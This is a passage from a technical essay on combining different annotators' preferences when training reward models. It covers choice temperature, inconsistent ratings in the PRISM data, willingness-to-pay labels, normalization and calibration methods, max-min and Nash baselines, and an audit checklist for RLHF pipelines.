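The sum of the fitted rewards is meaningful only if one unit of reward is worth the same to everyone. Comparisons cannot establish this. With a *choice temperature* $T$, which measures how noisy a person's choices are for a given difference in reward, the Bradley–Terry model becomes

$$P(x \succ y) = \sigma\left(\frac{r(x) - r(y)}{T}\right)$$

A person who chooses x 88% of the time could have a gap of 2 and a temperature of 1, or a gap of 4 and a temperature of 2. Both fit the data equally well. The standard model sets everyone's temperature to 1, which amounts to assuming that people who choose equally consistently care equally much.

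The assumption can determine which option wins. With 10 points to the unit, annotator 1 prefers x to y by 4 and picks x 98% of the time. But if annotator 1 is more careful than the others, with a temperature of 0.5, the same 98% corresponds to a gap of only 2. Halving annotator 1's scores gives y the higher total, as shown in the first section. If temperatures differ and nobody knows by how much, each person's rewards have an arbitrary unit as well as an arbitrary origin. That leaves only CN, under which no rule satisfies independence, strong Pareto and anonymity.

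Some methods estimate how noisy each annotator is, but they assume that everyone shares one reward function. In the model from *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), the chance of each choice depends only on a worker's reliability multiplied by the reward gap. Doubling all rewards and halving all reliabilities leaves these chances unchanged, so the paper sets the overall unit by convention. The workers' relative reliabilities are still meaningful because everyone is judging the same gaps. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) also assumes a shared reward, and its method requires a known component in the noise term to separate that term from the reward.

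A shared reward is reasonable when annotators check facts or arithmetic, but much less so when they disagree about values. Shejole and colleagues assign negative reliability to workers who consistently prefer the lower-reward response and call them adversarial, but workers who sincerely hold the opposite view would look the same.

The noise in a single person's choices may also be a poor measure of importance. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* compares correcting an obvious spelling mistake with correcting dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would choose the corrected response in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model treats the two improvements as equally large.

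### Ratings of identical responses

Ratings could provide information that comparisons lack, because a scale with labelled ends lets people report levels as well as differences. If everyone used the scale the same way, ratings would support full comparability.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues asked 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk to 21 language models and rate the responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100 but did not show participants the number. By chance, different participants sometimes entered the same prompt and received an identical response. In 40 such cases, the highest and lowest scores were 35.4 points apart on average. One polite reply to "Hello" received scores of 1, 24 and 100.

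Individual participants were much more consistent. In 44 cases, one person received the same response more than once, usually from two versions of the same model. The scores differed by 5.8 points on average, with a median of 1. This comparison somewhat overstates their consistency, since the identical responses usually appeared together. The samples are also small, and many of the exchanges are greetings. Even so, imprecision in placing the slider cannot explain most of the 35-point difference between people.

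The remaining explanations are that people use the scale differently or that they value the response differently. Kirk and colleagues say their data cannot separate the two. Someone who gives low scores throughout may be a strict rater, or may belong to a community that the models serve badly. Adjusting the scores would correct the first problem but hide the second. The adjustment barely changed Kirk and colleagues' ranking of whole models. That is some reassurance for a developer choosing between models using thousands of ratings, but much less for one choosing between two responses with three annotators.

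A person's preferences can also depend on how the researcher asks. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited 530 of the participants back to compare four models. Participants' ratings and their explicit rankings put the same model first only 68.8% of the time. In 72.3% of cases, ratings agreed with the amounts participants said they would pay. Both figures are well above chance for four models, but a developer who treats ratings as utilities should expect a different method to give a different winner fairly often.

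### What people would pay

Asking people how much they would pay to replace one response with a better one measures the strength of their preference on a familiar scale. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* reports over 25,000 such judgments from five labelers, who said that making them took about 6 to 10% longer than only choosing the better response.

One experiment tested whether payments contain useful information about strength of preference. It used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that a labeler could judge the two models as a whole. Labelers gave their choices and payments for each prompt, then said which model they preferred overall. Training on payments favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, against 83.3% for training on choices alone. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the payment-based method matched the labeler's overall preference 91.7%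 of the time.

This is good evidence that payments help weigh one prompt against another. A labeler may prefer a model that wins on one prompt and loses on two if the win corrects a serious medical error. But the experiment compares each labeler's payments only with that labeler's own overall preference, so it does not test whether a dollar represents the same benefit to one labeler as to another.

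The paper does not need that comparison for its stated purpose, because it treats the labels as evidence of a single preference, the developer's, and says it is not addressing the problem of combining different people's preferences. It divides each labeler's payments by their standard deviation, on the grounds that multiplying a reward function by a constant leaves the preference unchanged. That is correct for one preference, but if the labelers have preferences of their own, dividing by five different numbers changes how much each labeler counts in the sum.

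Leaving the payments in dollars would not solve the problem, because what people will pay also depends on how much money they have. If annotator 1 is much richer than the other two, the payments could favour x even though y provides the greater total benefit. The participants in *PRISM-X* lived in 52 countries and bid between $0 and $10 for a weekly subscription. Their bids were hypothetical, as were the payments in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, so nobody had to give up anything to pay them.

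## Choosing a normalization and an aggregation rule

When people's scores are not comparable, a developer can still combine them by first *normalizing* them, which means rescaling each person's numbers to a common range, spread or baseline. Giving everyone the same scale does not by itself make their scores comparable, as Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024) note in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, where people report utilities between fixed limits.

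The simplest normalization is *range scaling*, which sets each person's worst response to 0 and best response to 1. It reverses the result for the three annotators:

| Response | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| y | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before scaling, x had the higher total. Annotator 1's scores span 80 points and the other two annotators' scores span 30 each, so after scaling, a point from annotator 1 counts three eighths as much as a point from either of the others. Any method that divides each person's scores by some number weights people's gains in this way, even if it looks like routine data cleaning.

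### Range or spread

Another common method divides each person's scores by their standard deviation, which measures how far the scores typically lie from that person's average. For the three annotators this also picks y, but the two methods can disagree:

| Response | Person 1 | Person 2 | Sum after range scaling | Sum after dividing by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.35 |
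| b | 5 | 100 | 1.05 | 2.12 |
| c | 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both people use the full 100-point range. Person 2's scores are all at the two ends of that range, so their standard deviation is 50. Person 1 gives one high score and three low ones, with a standard deviation of about 43. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives person 1's points about 17% more weight, enough to rank a above b.

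Sen argued in 1970 that range scaling is not uniquely fair. Setting each person's worst option to 0 and making their utilities add up to 1 would be just as symmetrical, and would pick a here. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* replies that some methods do better than others at giving everyone an "equal say", which it defines precisely in two ways. Range scaling follows from one definition under reasonable assumptions, while equalizing standard deviations follows from both, so the article tentatively favors the latter.

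The article also separates three reasons for normalizing. One might believe that people's utilities have the same spread. One might instead accept that the spreads differ, but think it unfair for a person with extremely strong preferences to dominate. Or there may be no fact about how the utilities compare, and people still need a common scale to reach an agreement. A developer who normalizes to estimate real benefits needs evidence that annotators have equal stakes. Equal stakes are implausible for a single prompt, since a question about drug doses may matter enormously to a patient and hardly at all to anyone else. A developer who only wants to limit each person's influence doesn't need this evidence, but has to accept that the patient's stake will count for less.

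Rescaling each annotator's scores once, across all prompts, lets some prompts matter more to an annotator than others. It works only if annotators have scored similar sets of prompts, because someone who saw only easy ones would have a narrow range and get too much weight. Rescaling separately for each choice can also make the recommendations go in a circle. When only two responses are available, range scaling gives each annotator's preferred response 1 and the other 0, so it amounts to majority voting, which can produce such cycles.

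### How other responses affect the result

Range-scaled sums do not depend on each person's origin and unit, and they satisfy strong Pareto and anonymity. By the impossibility result for non-comparable utilities, they must violate independence. Suppose the developer adds a fourth response, w, which the annotators score 10, 0 and 0. Annotator 1's range stays the same, but the other two ranges grow to 75 and 70 points. Response x now gets 1, 0.8 and 0.79, for a total of 2.59, while y still gets 2.5. So x wins again, although the annotators' original scores for x and y have not changed.

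Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, argues that violating independence reintroduces comparisons between people. Even on a private scale, the share of a person's range that a gap takes up is meaningful. In the original table, the gap between x and y is half of annotator 1's range and half of annotator 2's, so range scaling treats the two gaps as equal. Arrow remarked in 1967 that irrelevant alternatives "may permit empirically meaningful interpersonal comparisons". But whether half of one person's range is worth as much as half of another's is a judgment about welfare that cannot be derived from the numbers.

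Annotators can also gain by misreporting their scores, whether the scores are normalized or summed raw. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* states that no normalization is immune to lying if it respects unanimous preferences and has no dictator. With w included, annotator 2 could make y win by 2.5 to 2.45 by lowering the score for x from 60 to 50.

Duplicates are a problem particularly when dividing by the standard deviation. If the data for responses a to d include a second copy of a, range scaling still picks b, but dividing by the standard deviation switches from a to b, by 2.14 to 2.07. Halpern and colleagues describe a similar problem in reward models fitted to pooled comparisons. The problem is especially likely with language models, which often produce many versions of the same answer. One remedy is to weight each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closest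 to it, so that near-duplicates share a weight. The developer then has to decide when two responses count as close.

### Calibrating each rater

Instead of assuming that everyone's scores should have the same spread, a developer can estimate how each person uses the scale. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, did this for 1,394 participants in the PRISM dataset who had each given at least six ratings. Raj trained one reward model on everyone's preferences, then fitted a straight line for each participant that converts the model's reward into that participant's score:

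$$\text{score} = \text{offset}_i + \text{slope}_i \times \text{reward}$$

The offset reflects how generous a rater is, and the slope reflects how much the rater's scores change when the reward rises by one unit. A line fitted to a handful of ratings is unreliable, so the method pulls each slope and offset towards the population average, more strongly for raters who have given fewer ratings. Raj then tested the lines on ratings that were not used to fit them.

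| Method | Average error on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| One line for everyone | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 |
| Separate lines, pulled towards the average | 23.33 |

The full method reduces the error by 8.58%. Adjusting only the offsets reduces it by 7.46%, so most of the benefit comes from allowing for generous and strict raters. Offsets cancel out when comparing responses' summed scores if every annotator scores every response, but they matter when different annotators score different responses. The method made predictions worse for 28.1% of raters, and it takes about five ratings per person to beat a common line. It does not improve predictions of which of two responses a person prefers, since a line with a positive slope never changes the order of the responses.

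Calibration used in this way only predicts scores, so it keeps the differences between raters. To make scores comparable, a developer would have to run it in reverse, subtracting each rater's offset and dividing by the slope. Dividing by the slope is right if steep slopes come from a habit of using the ends of the scale, but it erases real intensity if they come from caring more. Raj attributes most of the variation in slopes on PRISM to differences in values, because the variation is much larger than noise in people's ratings would produce. This is a reason for caution about dividing, but not a conclusive one, because a lasting habit of using the ends of the scale would produce the same pattern.

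A shallow slope is also ambiguous, because each slope is measured against a reward model trained on everyone. A rater who disagrees with most people can have a shallow slope even if their scores vary widely, and dividing by that slope would inflate their scores for no good reason. The method also pulls raters with few ratings furthest towards the average, and Raj recommends checking the effect on minority raters when unusual views matter to the decision.

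### Baselines for max-min and Nash objectives

Some methods for pluralistic alignment train a model to maximize the reward of the worst-served group (a *max-min* objective) or the product of all groups' rewards (a Nash objective). Rewards learned from comparisons include an arbitrary constant for each group. If one group's constant happens to be very low, that group looks worst off whatever the model does, and a max-min objective largely ignores everyone else. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, avoid this by subtracting a baseline from each group's reward:

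$$\tilde r_i(x) = r_i(x) - \lambda \log \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \text{ref}}\left[e^{r_i(w)/\lambda}\right]$$

The average runs over responses $w$ from the reference model, which is the model before this stage of training. The parameter $\lambda$ sets how strongly training penalizes departures from that model. The baseline is a kind of average reward, weighted towards the best responses. Adding a constant to a group's rewards raises the baseline by the same amount, so the constant cancels. The result is positive when a model trained for that group alone would give response $x$ more often than the reference model does.

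The result of a max-min rule on the three annotators' scores depends heavily on the baseline. In the last two rows, the reference model gives each of the three responses equally often.

| Baseline for each annotator | Lowest gain from x | Lowest gain from y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A score of 0 | 55 | 50 | x |
| The annotator's score for z | 15 | 30 | y |
| Average score under the reference model | 0 | 0 | Tie |
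| The formula above, with $\lambda$ = 10 points | –6 | –29 | x |

Max-min also needs a common unit, which a baseline does not supply. If we measure gains from z, dividing annotator 1's scores by 4 changes the lowest gains to 15 for x and 10 for y, so x wins instead. The same division would not change the Nash rule's choice.

The Nash rule requires every gain to be positive. In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) learn a separate reward function for each party and add one constant to all the rewards to keep them positive. Comparisons cannot determine this constant, yet Zhong and colleagues point out that changing it can change which policy is best. Suppose response p gives two parties rewards of 1 and 9, while response q gives them 4 each. The Nash products are 9 and 16, so q wins. Adding 10 to every reward makes the products 209 and 196, so p wins. The larger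 the constant, the more closely the Nash rule agrees with the utilitarian rule, which maximizes the sum of rewards. A developer who adds a large constant to make sure rewards stay positive therefore ends up close to the utilitarian rule.

Using the reference model as the baseline also involves a judgment about fairness. Suppose levels are comparable, and training raises one group from 90 to 92 and another from 20 to 40. A max-min rule applied to gains gives priority to the group at 92, because it gained only 2. This makes sense if the reference model is a fair starting point for bargaining, but much less sense if the aim is to help people whom the reference model serves badly.

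### Ranks, common units and partial comparability

If no normalization is convincing, the developer can rely on the order of each person's preferences alone. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) objects to summing rewards because doubling one person's rewards can change the collective choice, even though that person would still choose the same things. It instead aggregates preferences over policies, which are rules for how an AI system acts in each situation. Nobody could rank all possible policies one by one, so the paper describes each policy by how often it leads to each action in each situation. These descriptions form a geometric solid, and a policy's rank for a person is the share of the solid's volume made up of policies that person likes less.

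Adding up these shares gives a version of the Borda count. Another of their rules, *quantile fairness*, chooses a policy that ranks as high as possible for everyone, and it did especially well on fairness in their experiments. But beating 80% of the alternatives counts the same for everyone, even for someone who barely cares which policy is chosen. The shares also depend on which policies are possible, so these rules violate independence too. For the three annotators, the Borda count picks y over x by 5 points to 4. It agrees with range scaling here because each annotator's scores are evenly spaced.

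Alternatively, the developer can try to justify a common unit. In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Peter Caradonna and Zachary Raines propose measuring everyone's utility against something external. If adding *t* units of some good raises everyone's utility by *t*, whatever they already have, then a utility difference of *t* equals the value of *t* more units of that good for everyone. The good can be abstract, as long as more of it is always better and adding the same amount to two options never reverses anyone's preference between them. They prove that a planner who relies only on the comparisons such a unit supports, and otherwise accepts Arrow's conditions, must add up the utilities.

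Annotators could use waiting time as such a unit by saying how many extra minutes they would wait to get x instead of y. A developer could test whether adding ten minutes to both waits ever reverses a preference. No such test can show that a minute matters as much to a retired person as to a busy doctor. Caradonna and Raines do not claim that their utilities measure how people feel, and they show that several units may qualify and lead to different rankings. When preferences are over gambles, the only difference between summing expected utilities, summing range-scaled utilities and applying the Nash rule is the unit. Choosing among the units requires further economic or ethical arguments.

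Sen's partial comparability requires only a range of plausible weights. In the worst case for a response, the people who gain from it have the smallest weight and those who lose have the largest. If the largest weight is *k* times the smallest, the response wins even in this case if the ratio of total gains to total losses is greater than *k*. For x against y, that ratio is 40 to 30, so x beats y whenever the largest weight is less than 4/3 times the smallest.

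Range scaling ranks y above x because it gives annotators 2 and 3 weights 8/3 times as large as annotator 1's, well outside that limit. The choice between raw and range-scaled totals therefore depends on whether points from annotators 2 and 3 could be worth at least a third more than annotator 1's. If the developer thinks they might be, x and y remain unranked. As the range of possible weights widens, fewer pairs of responses can be ranked, until the only ones left are those on which all annotators agree.

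This method satisfies independence but leaves the ranking incomplete. When two responses remain unranked, the developer can collect more evidence about how strongly people feel. Halpern and colleagues note that the time annotators take to choose can provide this evidence. If there isn't time to collect more, the developer can use a majority vote, and should say that the scores did not rank the two responses.

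### An audit checklist

Developers have to choose annotators, write instructions, check the answers and combine them. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), their technical reports often justify these choices only in part or not at all. Someone auditing a pipeline could make the following checks:

1. Read the instructions to see whether annotators judge their own benefit or the quality of a response for people in general.
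2. Confirm that the data record who made each judgment. Otherwise nobody can rescale or calibrate individual annotators' scores.
3. Show annotators some items twice, then repeat the aggregation without the least consistent annotators. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), inconsistent annotators judged harm more permissively, and keeping only the most consistent ones changed the majority label on 17 prompts.
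4. List the differences between people's scores that the pipeline removes, along with the evidence that they reflect scale use. Note whose weight falls most.
5. Shift and stretch individual annotators' scores, and add, remove and duplicate responses, to see whether the winner changes.
6. For a max-min or Nash objective, find each group's baseline and repeat the calculation with another reasonable one.
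7. For close decisions, divide the total gains by the total losses and ask whether people's units could differ by that factor.
8. Find pairs of responses on which all annotators agree, and check that the reward model ranks them the same way. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that it may not, because a reward model has to fit all comparisons with the same limited set of parameters.
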